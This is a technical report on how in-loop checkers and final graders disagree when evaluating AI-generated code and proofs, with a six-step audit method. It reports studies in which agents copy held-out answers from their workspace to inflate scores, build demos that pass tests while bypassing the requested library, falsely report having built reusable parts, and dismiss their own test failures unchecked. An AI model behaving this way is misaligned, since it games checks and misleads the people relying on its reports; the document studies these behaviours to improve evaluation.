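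### Rejecting new assumptions in Verus and Dafny

An evaluator of verified software has to check that the model hasn't assumed what it should prove or changed the task so that there is less to prove.

Strelbytska and colleagues use a separate check for each. They took models of real distributed systems written in TLA+, a notation for describing how a system may behave over time, translated them into Verus, and asked LLM agents to prove properties of them. One check parses the file before and after the agent's work and compares everything that defines the problem, including the contracts, the definitions they use and the executable code. The agent may add lemmas and definitions but may not change or delete the originals.

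The other check rejects any `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` or `axiom` that was not in the original file. It compares the two files because the task may contain legitimate assumptions. It also catches tricks that a simple text search would miss, such as importing `admit` under another name or hiding an `assume` inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands into code.

Dafny has the same problem. A script that searches only for `assume false` would miss `assume 1 == 2`, which has the same effect. Rejecting every new assumption avoids having to list the harmful ones.

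Strelbytska and colleagues compared eleven models on 40 of these tasks. A model could submit up to ten versions of a proof and received Verus's error messages after each failure. Each file was searched for new assumptions only after Verus had accepted it, and a proof had to pass both checks to count.

These checks still do not show whether the theorem is worth proving. One of the specifications described how a group of computers elects a leader, and the agent had to prove that no two computers lead in the same term. The agent first argued that the property was false and gave a ten-step counterexample, but a second agent found that the specification did not permit even the first step. The first agent then proved the property, and Verus accepted the proof. The proof succeeded because mistakes in the specification prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate. Without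 candidates there can never be two leaders, so the theorem is true but does not establish the property for a working election.

### A finished proof of the wrong contract

In that example, a person wrote the faulty specification. The danger is greater when a model writes both the contract and the proof, because a weak contract is often easier to prove. The contract for `larger` at the start of this section is too weak because it requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs but doesn't require it to equal one of them. A function that always returned the largest 32-bit number would pass.

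In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran four systems for generating Verus contracts and proofs, with five models, on 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 resulting files, and 7,081 of the accepted files contained the function the task asked for.

One accepted contract was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

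Each accepted file went through three further checks:

- A triviality check asked Verus to prove that the contract permits no input at all, or that its guarantee is true of every output.
- A set of test cases, 11,641 across all the tasks, checked whether the contract allowed correct results and ruled out wrong results and invalid inputs.
- A comparison asked Verus to prove that the contract was equivalent to a reference contract supplied with the task.

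For the comparison, let P be the generated contract's condition on inputs and Q its guarantee about outputs, and let P₀ and Q₀ be those of the reference. Verus tries to prove four implications:

P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀, Q₀ ⇒ Q

If all four hold, the contracts are equivalent. In the shortest-list example, Q ⇒ Q₀ fails because [9] satisfies the generated guarantee but not the reference one.

Only 2,995 of the accepted files, or 42.3%, passed all three checks. At least one check flagged another 53.5%, and the rest had incomplete results. A failed comparison means only that Verus did not find a proof. The two contracts may still agree on every permitted input, so these results do not show that more than half of the contracts were faulty. One contract, for example, failed only because the comparison included empty arrays, which the function never receives.

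Stronger evidence, either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract is trivial, exists for 44.7% of the flagged files, or about 24% of all accepted files. The true share of faulty contracts, measured against the references, is therefore probably between a quarter and 58%.

The test cases alone were not a good substitute for comparing the files with the reference. They rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, but of the files that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to it.

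Acceptance rates were also misleading for comparing systems. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus had 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus had 73.4%, but about 13% of AutoVerus's contracts had a guarantee that any output would satisfy, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. With Qwen-Coder, StarVerus's acceptance rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than that of a third system, VeruSAGE, but the shares of their contracts that matched the reference differed by at most half a point.

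The references can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. One reference, for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts for that task did require this, and the comparison had flagged them all. After the researchers corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 proved equivalent to it. The share of defects among all 762 references is probably much lower, since the 61 were chosen because they looked suspicious.

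Lean benchmarks have the same weakness, because someone has to translate each problem into a formal statement. One Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determining when equality holds. Several versions of MiniF2F include only the inequality, so a complete Lean proof can omit the equality case.

Mistranslation can also make a problem impossible. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may become false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with provable defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and since one raises scores and the other lowers them, the overall pass rate may look reasonable even when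 many statements are wrong.

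## Tests the system can run and tests kept back for scoring

Most of the loose checkers in the last three sections tested something other than a program's behaviour, such as whether it compiles or exits cleanly. Many systems instead run real tests during generation. The checker and the final grader then both test behaviour, and their results differ because the final tests cover more of it.

Light, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SFS*, note that a system graded on hidden tests may receive some visible ones or write its own. Some systems can even run the scoring tests while they work. The loop may therefore use any of three suites:

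- tests that the model writes itself, based on its own reading of the task
- a public part of the official suite
- the official suite

If the final suite includes all the visible tests, the loop can accept a program that the final suite would fail, but it can't reject one that the final suite would pass, because a program that fails a visible test also fails the final suite. If the model writes its own tests, the loop can make both errors, because the model may write a test with the wrong expected result.

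### A public part of the suite

HumanEval+ widens a test suite by adding more inputs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) instead splits its tests into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour or attack. It uses 31 small Python tasks in which careless code creates a security hole, and a program must pass both functional and security tests. A hidden test might check the same security property as a visible one but with a different encoding or deeper nesting. One program for validating web addresses passed every visible test but failed hidden tests that used deeply nested subdomains, login details inside the address, and encoded separators.

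The repair loop ran the visible tests, showed the model some or all of the failures, and allowed up to two revisions. It stopped as soon as the program passed every visible test. Liang and colleagues then ran the hidden tests once. Each row below covers 465 programs from five models:

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
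| Task description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) | 201 |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) | 316 |
| Description, then all failures | 360 | 49 (13.6%) | 311 |
| Description, then selected failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) | 310 |

Showing the model the visible tests at the start produced the most programs that passed everything, but it also made passing the visible tests the least reliable sign that a program would pass the rest. An evaluator who looked only at the percentages would prefer the models given no tests, although they produced about a third fewer programs that passed everything. Scoring with the visible tests alone would overstate the share of such programs by about 3 percentage points in the first row and 16 in the second.

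The table also shows that a pass after repair is less reliable than a pass at the first attempt. Both repair loops started from the programs in the first row and left alone the 213 that had already passed, so repair added 147 visible passes. Of those 147 programs, 37 or 38 (about 25%) failed a hidden test, compared with 5.6% of the programs that passed at the first attempt. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar difference on SWE-bench, and here too the repaired programs probably came from harder tasks.

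The hidden tests were not strictly harder than the visible ones. When the model saw all its failures, the loop gained 110 programs that passed every visible and hidden test, but only 83 programs went from failing the hidden tests to passing them. At least 27 of the 110 had therefore passed every hidden test before the repair, so the grader would have accepted them without it.

Extra rounds of repair can't help once the visible tests all pass. On one of the three benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Flash received the visible tests at the start and passed them in all 55 runs. There were no failures to repair, so the loop made no revisions, yet 18.2% of the programs failed the hidden tests.

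These percentages are rough because the 465 programs in each row are repeated attempts at the same 31 tasks. None of the study's differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Tests that the agent writes

The gap is wider when agents write their own tests. *FeatureArc* used 73 features from real software projects, each built in 2 to 10 stages. Ten agents received the specification for one stage at a time and kept building on their own code. They did not see the results of the hidden tests.

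Of the stages that ended on a passing self-test, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 45.2% of those that ended on a failing self-test and 50.4% of all stages. The agent's own test result is therefore very weak evidence of whether the code is right. When agents are compared on the same stage of the same task, the gap in hidden-test pass rates between passing and failing self-tests is similar, at 5 points.

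The outcome of the previous stage was much more informative. When an agent had passed the previous stage and its new self-test passed, its code also passed the hidden tests 71.3% of the time. When the agent had failed the previous stage, a passing self-test was matched by a pass on the hidden tests in only 24.5% of 713 cases. Agents seldom retested earlier work, and in 94.9% of the stages after a failure they never noticed the old error, so a test of the new code could pass while the code it was built on was still broken.

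Untested requirements explained only some of the failures. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every requirement in the specification, yet 45% of those stages still failed the hidden tests. A test can exercise the right feature but check for the wrong result. If a model misreads the specification, it may write the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test will pass.

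*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measured the quality of agent-written tests by running them on deliberately faulty versions of a program. The agent that most often produced a passing test did so for 82.8% of the tasks, but its tests caught all the required faults on only 33.8%. Of the tests that missed some faults, 77.9% ran faulty code and still passed, so they needed better expected results more than greater line coverage.

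Agents also dismiss failures in their own tests. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or existed before them. It checked that explanation in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the code it started from. Some of the unchecked explanations may have been right, since nearly half of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests.

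An agent can also run a project's existing tests. Other people wrote them, so they aren't based on the agent's misreading, but they mostly check old behaviour. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed requests. In 184 of them, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed, and in 93 of those 184, that last run was of the project's own suite.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a compiler that passed all of its agent-written tests but could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed many missing features, which took about another week to add and debug.

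### When the answers are in the workspace

A visible check is even weaker if the agent has access to the answers. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that build machine-learning models. The in-loop checker calculated a score on public data, and the correct answers were in the agent's workspace. The final grader used the same metric on private data. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and pressed the agent to improve it.

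In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts at a yes-or-no prediction task based on census data. In all ten runs, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut and reached 100% accuracy on the public data, but the average on the private data was about 81%.

The main experiment ran each of 13 models three times on each of 34 tasks, with up to 30 rounds per run. Agents exploited the answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) They usually copied the answers into their predictions or trained their models on them. GPT-5.4 labelled the runs for exploitation. In a sample of 214 rounds that people also labelled, it missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged two, so the total is probably too low.

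The shortcut inflated scores more in some tasks than in others. In a task on locating characters in old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the private data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the answers in a task on converting written Russian to its spoken form, and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the private data. When told not to copy, it scored 0.97 on both, so the shortcut had added only 0.03 to its public score.

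Models that did better on the private data also tended to exploit the public answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, but the correlation gives no reason to expect that greater ability alone will stop the exploitation.

Chen and colleagues also varied the user's messages, running each version 12 times. With mild encouragement, 25% of runs exploited the answers within five rounds. With insistent demands for a higher score, 75% did, though the figure fell to 42% when the messages were abusive. An explicit ban on using the answers reduced the number of runs with any exploitation from 12 to 1. A softer reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test reduced it only to 9. In one of those runs, the agent decided that it should not train on the answers and then copied them straight into its submission.

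### The scoring tests inside the loop

If the loop runs the official suite, the checker and the final grader match. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined what agents deliver in that case, using GitHub's Copilot coding agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agent received a working data table written in React, a web framework, and had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular. The task asked for a library of parts that developers could reuse in their own applications. The grader ran 222 browser tests of behaviour such as sorting rows and resizing columns.

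In six runs, the agent had no access to these tests. In the other 12, it could run them at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. For half of those 12, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

Browser tests can examine a library only through an application that uses it, so an agent had to build a demo to run them. The tests did not check whether the demo's behaviour came from the library. Ma and colleagues therefore inspected the code for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing, and moving around the grid. They counted how many runs had at least one of these written into the demo instead of the library.

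| Model | Could run the tests? | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 222 in all six runs | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with their own small tests, which did not involve using the table in a browser as a user would. With the tests, their scores were nearly always perfect, but in seven of the 12 runs at least one function worked only in the demo. The library either had no code for that function or had code that the demo never called. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had built the reusable parts.

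To confirm what the inspection found, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in one run from each model. The GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 resizing tests because the demo had its own copy of the feature. The Claude version, whose demo did use the library, failed 12 of them.

The agents passed an accurate test suite but did not deliver what the user wanted, because neither the loop nor the grader checked that the library was reusable. Running the scoring tests in the loop gave the agents a precise target, and they put much of their effort into the demo those tests covered. The low GPT-5.5 score fits this explanation, since the agent in that run had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced an incomplete library much like those from the runs without access.

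Four of the six Claude runs with access reached 222 with the library in use, so the result was not inevitable. But those four still lacked the package file and unit tests that Claude included in every run without access. The experiment covers one task, with three runs for each model and set of instructions. The agents without access built no demos, so Ma and colleagues wrote them, and those agents' six scores depend partly on the quality of the demos.

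### When the hidden tests are wrong

Failing a hidden test doesn't always make a program wrong, although this report has counted it that way so far. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. An issue reports that a date field in Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year, but doesn't specify what the field should return instead. A reasonable fix is to return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. The hidden test accepts only the text "0-0-0", so this fix fails.

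Suppose an agent makes a reasonable fix and its own test shows that the crash is gone, but the stricter final grader rejects the patch. If the patch makes the change requested in the issue, the grader has made a false rejection. An evaluator would instead record a false acceptance by the agent's test, which served as the in-loop checker.

When the loop accepts a program that the grader fails, comparing the two verdicts doesn't show which is right. In the example of 100 programs, this happened with 20. If 6 of those were correct, the true number of good programs would be 66. The loop's count of 80 would then be too high by 14, not 20, and the grader's count of 60 would be too low by 6.

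OpenAI has audited two widely used benchmarks for such faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task did not ask for. One such task came from a code change that fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

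The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and by their labels 249 (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

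Some of the 30% of tasks that are broken have tests that cover too little, so they accept incomplete solutions rather than reject correct ones. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review. The best models also passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if only 70% are sound, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

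Some of those passes may be due to weak tests and others to memory. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An overly strict test can therefore fail a model that solves the problem independently but pass one that has seen the official answer.

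OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since its Codex agent had scored much lower on SWE-Bench Pro than on other tests, according to The Decoder. But outside estimates of the number of faulty tasks are also high. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online post, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task and its tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. They flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro and 23% of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that human reviewers or past results had already classified, the method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

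These faults cast some doubt on results that rely on hidden tests. Some of the SWE-bench Verified patches that Yang and colleagues counted as failures after a passing self-test may have been correct. The *FeatureArc* results look more reliable. One of its researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the first failed expectation was stated in the specifications or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

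Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how many correct patches the strict tests reject. They had a model loosen the tests for the flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 entries on the leaderboard. With the looser tests, 61% passed, which would raise the entries' scores by about 9 percentage points on average. However, looser tests can let bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so a similar effect could account for nearly half of the 61%.

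The same benchmark also has the opposite fault. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stronger tests, and counting the patches they rejected as failures would lower the scores of 30 top entries by about 15 points on average. The two groups of entries may not be identical, but both corrections are large and point in opposite directions, so the official score could be more accurate than either correction alone would suggest.

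## How evaluators find a mismatch

Researchers found many of the mismatches described so far when they ran a second check on programs they had already saved. An evaluator can also search for mismatches deliberately, with a six-step audit.

The first three steps use an invented example in which a team has built a system that translates 200 JavaScript files into TypeScript. After each attempt, a script runs the TypeScript compiler, discards any message with the code TS2345 (an argument of the wrong type), and accepts the file if no error message remains. Otherwise the model gets the remaining messages and tries again. The logs contain 150 acceptances, and the team plans to report a pass rate of 75%. The benchmark's grader also runs the compiler but doesn't discard any messages.

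### 1. Compare the configurations

The evaluator writes down everything that could affect the checker's or the final grader's verdict, including tool versions, flags, filtered error classes, time limits, selected tests, and the rule that turns the tool's output into a pass or fail.

| Setting | Loop | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | 5.9.3 | 5.9.3 |
| "strict" | On | On |
| Discarded errors | TS2345 | None |
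| Time limit | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepts a file if | no error message remains | the exit code is zero |

The discarded error class is easy to spot. The problem in the last two rows is worse and harder to notice. If the compiler takes more than five seconds, the script stops it before it has printed anything, finds no error message, and accepts the file.

This step shows where the checkers could disagree but not how often they do. It also covers only the settings someone wrote down. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked their translations in strict mode, they also kept the language version, standard libraries and installed type descriptions the same for every method.

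A grader's results can depend heavily on its configuration. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four programs that grade answers to math problems, two of which were configurations of one library, Math-Verify. The default configuration reads answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other reads plain expressions. Xin paired correct answers with rewritten versions that had the same meaning, such as the same fraction typeset at a different size. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs.

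The figure comes from mathematical answers rather than code, so it does not show how often two compiler configurations disagree. It also includes forms that the plain configuration is not meant to read. Two of these, both involving fractions, account for more than a third of the disagreements. Still, if a paper names only the library, readers cannot tell which configuration produced the score. Xin recommends reporting the version and configuration too.

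### 2. Regrade every saved output

Next, the evaluator runs both checkers on all 200 files, including the 50 that the loop rejected. The evaluator reruns the in-loop checker because the log may contain its verdict on an earlier version of a file. Some checkers also change their verdicts from run to run. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models write checkers, found an official grader that gave opposite verdicts on the same submission.

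In the example, regrading gives this table:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop accepts | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Loop rejects | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The pass rate is 64% under the official grader, so the planned figure was 11 points too high. Regrading only the accepted files would have missed the two false rejections.

The grader's error messages help explain the disagreements. Of the 24 false acceptances, 19 contain only TS2345 errors. The other five contain errors that the loop should have reported, and all five take more than five seconds to compile.

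The filter and the time limit both make the loop more lenient, so neither can explain the two files that only the grader passes. The list of settings must be incomplete. Both files import a file-handling library, and only the grader's machine has type descriptions for that library.

The two checkers agree on 174 of the 200 files, or 87%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

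κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The loop accepts 75% of files and the grader 64%, so pₑ = 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.57, and κ is 0.70. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used kappa to measure how well model-written checkers agreed with official graders. They counted a missing verdict as an error. On SWE-bench Verified, kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.72 for checkers written by one model in eight agent frameworks. Kappa doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections, so it can't replace the table.

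Regrading reveals only the faults the model happened to make. If none of the 200 files uses a missing property, the table doesn't show whether the loop would report one.

### 3. Test both checkers on known programs

The evaluator writes a small faulty program for each class of error that the checker might ignore. Each program contains only one error, since a second could cause a rejection and hide the fact that the checker ignores the first. The evaluator also writes several correct programs.

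| Program | Loop | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Accepts | Accepts |
| Correct program that imports the file-handling library | Rejects | Accepts |
| Wrong argument type: `Math.sqrt("9")` (TS2345) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Text assigned to a number variable (TS2322) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Missing property (TS2339) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Very large program with one TS2322 error | Accepts | Rejects |

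The results confirm all three causes and show that the loop reports missing properties. They don't show how common each error is in real output, which the regraded files are meant to measure. If the grader accepts a supposedly bad program, either the program is valid or the grader is also missing a check.

Mutation testing can show whether the set of programs is complete. The evaluator weakens the grader, for example by making it discard TS2322, and runs the programs again. If no verdict changes, none of the programs tests that error class. Yin and colleagues applied 1,410 such changes to the graders in their benchmark and kept only tasks whose test cases exposed every change.

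Evaluators need to test a checker on known-good programs as much as on known-bad ones. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks, 47 of which involved fixing code, and ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases whose correct verdicts were known. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good ones.

Many of these checkers rejected every program. Such checkers caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. A checker like this would get a perfect score on a test that contained only known-bad programs.

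The correct programs used to test a checker should also differ from one another. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, two checkers disallowed changes to a folder that valid fixes could change, and each rejected all four correct patches. The agent that wrote the checkers had tested them only on patches to other folders, so its tests had passed.

Varying the bad programs can reveal the rule behind a grader's error. One grader in Xin's audit accepted 16% of answers that were wrong by exactly one. Grouping these cases by the size of the correct answer showed that the grader accepted none below 10,000 and all from 10,000 up, because it allowed a relative error of 0.0001.

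The same grader crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers that had been rewritten in forms it was meant to handle, and accepted the rest. Xin therefore counted "no verdict" separately from "rejected". Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every bad answer would appear to have rejected them all.

### 4. Submit programs that do nothing

Comparing the two checkers' results does not reveal a bad program that both accept. Trivial submissions can expose some of the flaws the checkers share, as Kali did for automated program repair with patches that only removed functionality.

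For the TypeScript system, the evaluator could submit an empty file and then the original JavaScript with `// @ts-nocheck` at the top, a comment that turns off type checking for that file. Both checkers would accept both submissions. To reject them, the grader would need a rule against the comment and some test of what the program does.

Official graders often fail such tests. Yin and colleagues examined 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and removed 35 because the grader counted skipped tests as passes. They also removed three SWE-bench tasks in which a patch that changed nothing could pass because the grader gave full credit when it counted no tests.

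Benchmark developers can run these checks before release. For each of the 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a missing or invalid submission received the lowest score and that the unchanged starting files received the expected baseline score.

A checker that rejects an empty program may still accept an incomplete one, so some evaluators test both. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues removed one of the lines added by a correct patch, or stopped a solution script partway through. Removing a line does not always break a program, so they manually inspected every case where the official verdict differed from the one they had intended.

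### 5. Read a sample of the disagreements

To find out which checker erred, evaluators have to compare the program with the task's requirements, preferably without knowing which checker accepted it. The programs they review should include some that only the generation-time checker accepted, some that only the final grader accepted, and some on which the two agreed, since both can be wrong about the same program.

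In the TypeScript example, the evaluator can read all 26 disagreements. Suppose that in four of the 19 files with only TS2345 errors, the call is correct and an outside library's type description is out of date. The grader was wrong about those four, and the number of good translations rises from 128 to 132, or 66%. But if the score is meant to show only whether a file compiles in the official setup, those four still count as failures. The team needs to decide what the score means before anyone reads the disagreements.

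A small sample leaves considerable uncertainty. If the evaluator reads 20 disagreements chosen at random from several hundred and finds the grader right in all 20, the grader could still be wrong in up to 14% of the full set, at 95% confidence.

This kind of review can also improve the grader. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a benchmark of office work such as editing documents and spreadsheets, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their grading code's verdicts with human verdicts and resolved the discrepancies over several rounds. Yin and colleagues settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements, and found five tasks in which the official answer key conflicted with the rules on which arguments a solution could leave out.

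### 6. Compare methods with a paired test

To compare two methods, the evaluator scores both on the same tasks with the same final grader, then asks whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose methods A and B each attempt 100 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| A fails | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 tasks where the methods' results differed. If the methods were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 14 in 18 tosses is 3.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for B's lead.

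There is also an approximate version. With b tasks that only A passes and c that only B passes, it calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For this table the result is 81/18 = 4.5, which gives a probability of 3.4%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 results differ and the approximation otherwise. The test can compare two checkers as well as two methods. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it to two ways of scoring the same model on the same items.

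A test that treated A's and B's results as two unrelated groups would give a probability of about 15% and would not detect the difference. Pairing is more sensitive because it controls for the difficulty of each item, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains. The totals alone are not enough for the paired test. If A had passed 20 tasks that B failed, and B had passed 30 that A failed, B would still lead by 64 to 54, but the probability would be 20%.

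The test has to use the final grader. In the Rust experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 50 programs compiled only with the new system and 21 only with the baseline, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. When success also required the right output, 8 programs succeeded only with the new system and 11 only with the baseline, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The paper gives only totals for the strict TypeScript recheck. With Qwen3-4B, the new system passed 40 programs and the baseline passed 31. By the exact test, that lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the baseline passed at most four programs that the new system failed.

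McNemar's test can't detect a fault in the grader, so a lead that comes from a loose grader can still be highly statistically significant. The test also assumes one independent result per task, so running each of 100 tasks ten times does not give 1,000 independent results.

### When the hidden cases are harder

Comparing visible and hidden tests raises another problem, because the hidden cases may be harder. In OWE-Bench, agents can test their work on provided cases, but the final score comes from hidden ones. Cole and colleagues could apply the same scoring formula to both sets on 21 tasks. Across 14 models, the agents' final work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

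Part of this gap exists by design. Two of the tasks ask for a model that works on new machines or in new regions, and without them the gap falls to 12 points. To see how much of a gap comes from harder cases, Cole and colleagues score a fixed reference design on both sets where one exists:

excess gap = (agents' provided score − agents' hidden score) − (reference's provided score − reference's hidden score)

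If the agents fall from 80 to 60 and the reference falls from 95 to 85, the hidden cases appear to be about 10 points harder, which leaves the agents with an excess gap of 10 points. This comparison works best if nobody tuned the reference to the provided cases. A tuned reference would have a wider gap, which would hide part of the agents' excess.

On a task to design concrete building frames, the agents' gap exceeded the reference's by 0.107 on a scale where 1 is the target score (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so even the excess gap reflects more than overfitting.

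A smaller gap does not always mean a better system. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote programs that rebuild mechanical parts from drawings or scans and compare each result with the input. When Cole and colleagues disabled these comparisons, the gap on the drawing task shrank from 0.45 to 0.14. But the average score across the two tasks fell by 0.47 on the provided cases and 0.26 on the hidden ones.

### What regrading cannot show

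After the audit, the team can report that its system scored 64% under the official grader, but it still doesn't know what the system would have scored with that grader in the loop. The loop accepted the 19 files whose only errors were TS2345 and stopped working on them. A stricter loop would have sent those errors back to the model, and the model might have fixed every file or used up its budget without fixing any.

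Even the 126 files that both checkers accept might have turned out differently. Suppose the loop accepted the third attempt at a file, and the first two contained TS2345 errors as well as errors that the loop reported. If the loop had reported the TS2345 errors too, the model would probably have written a different third attempt, which could have been better or worse.

Regrading can support a stronger conclusion if the loop never shows the model error messages and starts over after each rejection. The checker then affects only when the loop stops. If each task has its own budget and the random draws stay the same, every task whose saved file passes the official grader would also pass if the loop used that grader. The team could then expect at least 128 passes. If it had saved every attempt, as in the audit of Lean proofs by their axioms, it could calculate the exact number.

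For a repair loop, the team has to run the system again. It should change only the in-loop checker and keep the tasks, model, budget and final grader the same. Because the model's output is partly random, several runs of each version would give a more reliable answer than one.

Cole and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a related question, whether more careful checking would improve an agent's work. They took 192 finished submissions and had a new run of the same model continue each one for an hour under two instructions. One asked only for improvements. The other also told the agent to compare each change with the current version on the provided cases, and to keep the original if no change did better.

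Under the second instruction, agents resubmitted the original unchanged 34 times, compared with 5 times under the simpler instruction (McNemar's test, p ≈ 10⁻⁷). But the average hidden score was nearly the same under both (difference −0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 1.7). Across the two instructions, 92 submissions were worse than the originals, and in 80 of those the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen.

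## How to design an evaluation so that the loop's verdict cannot become the score

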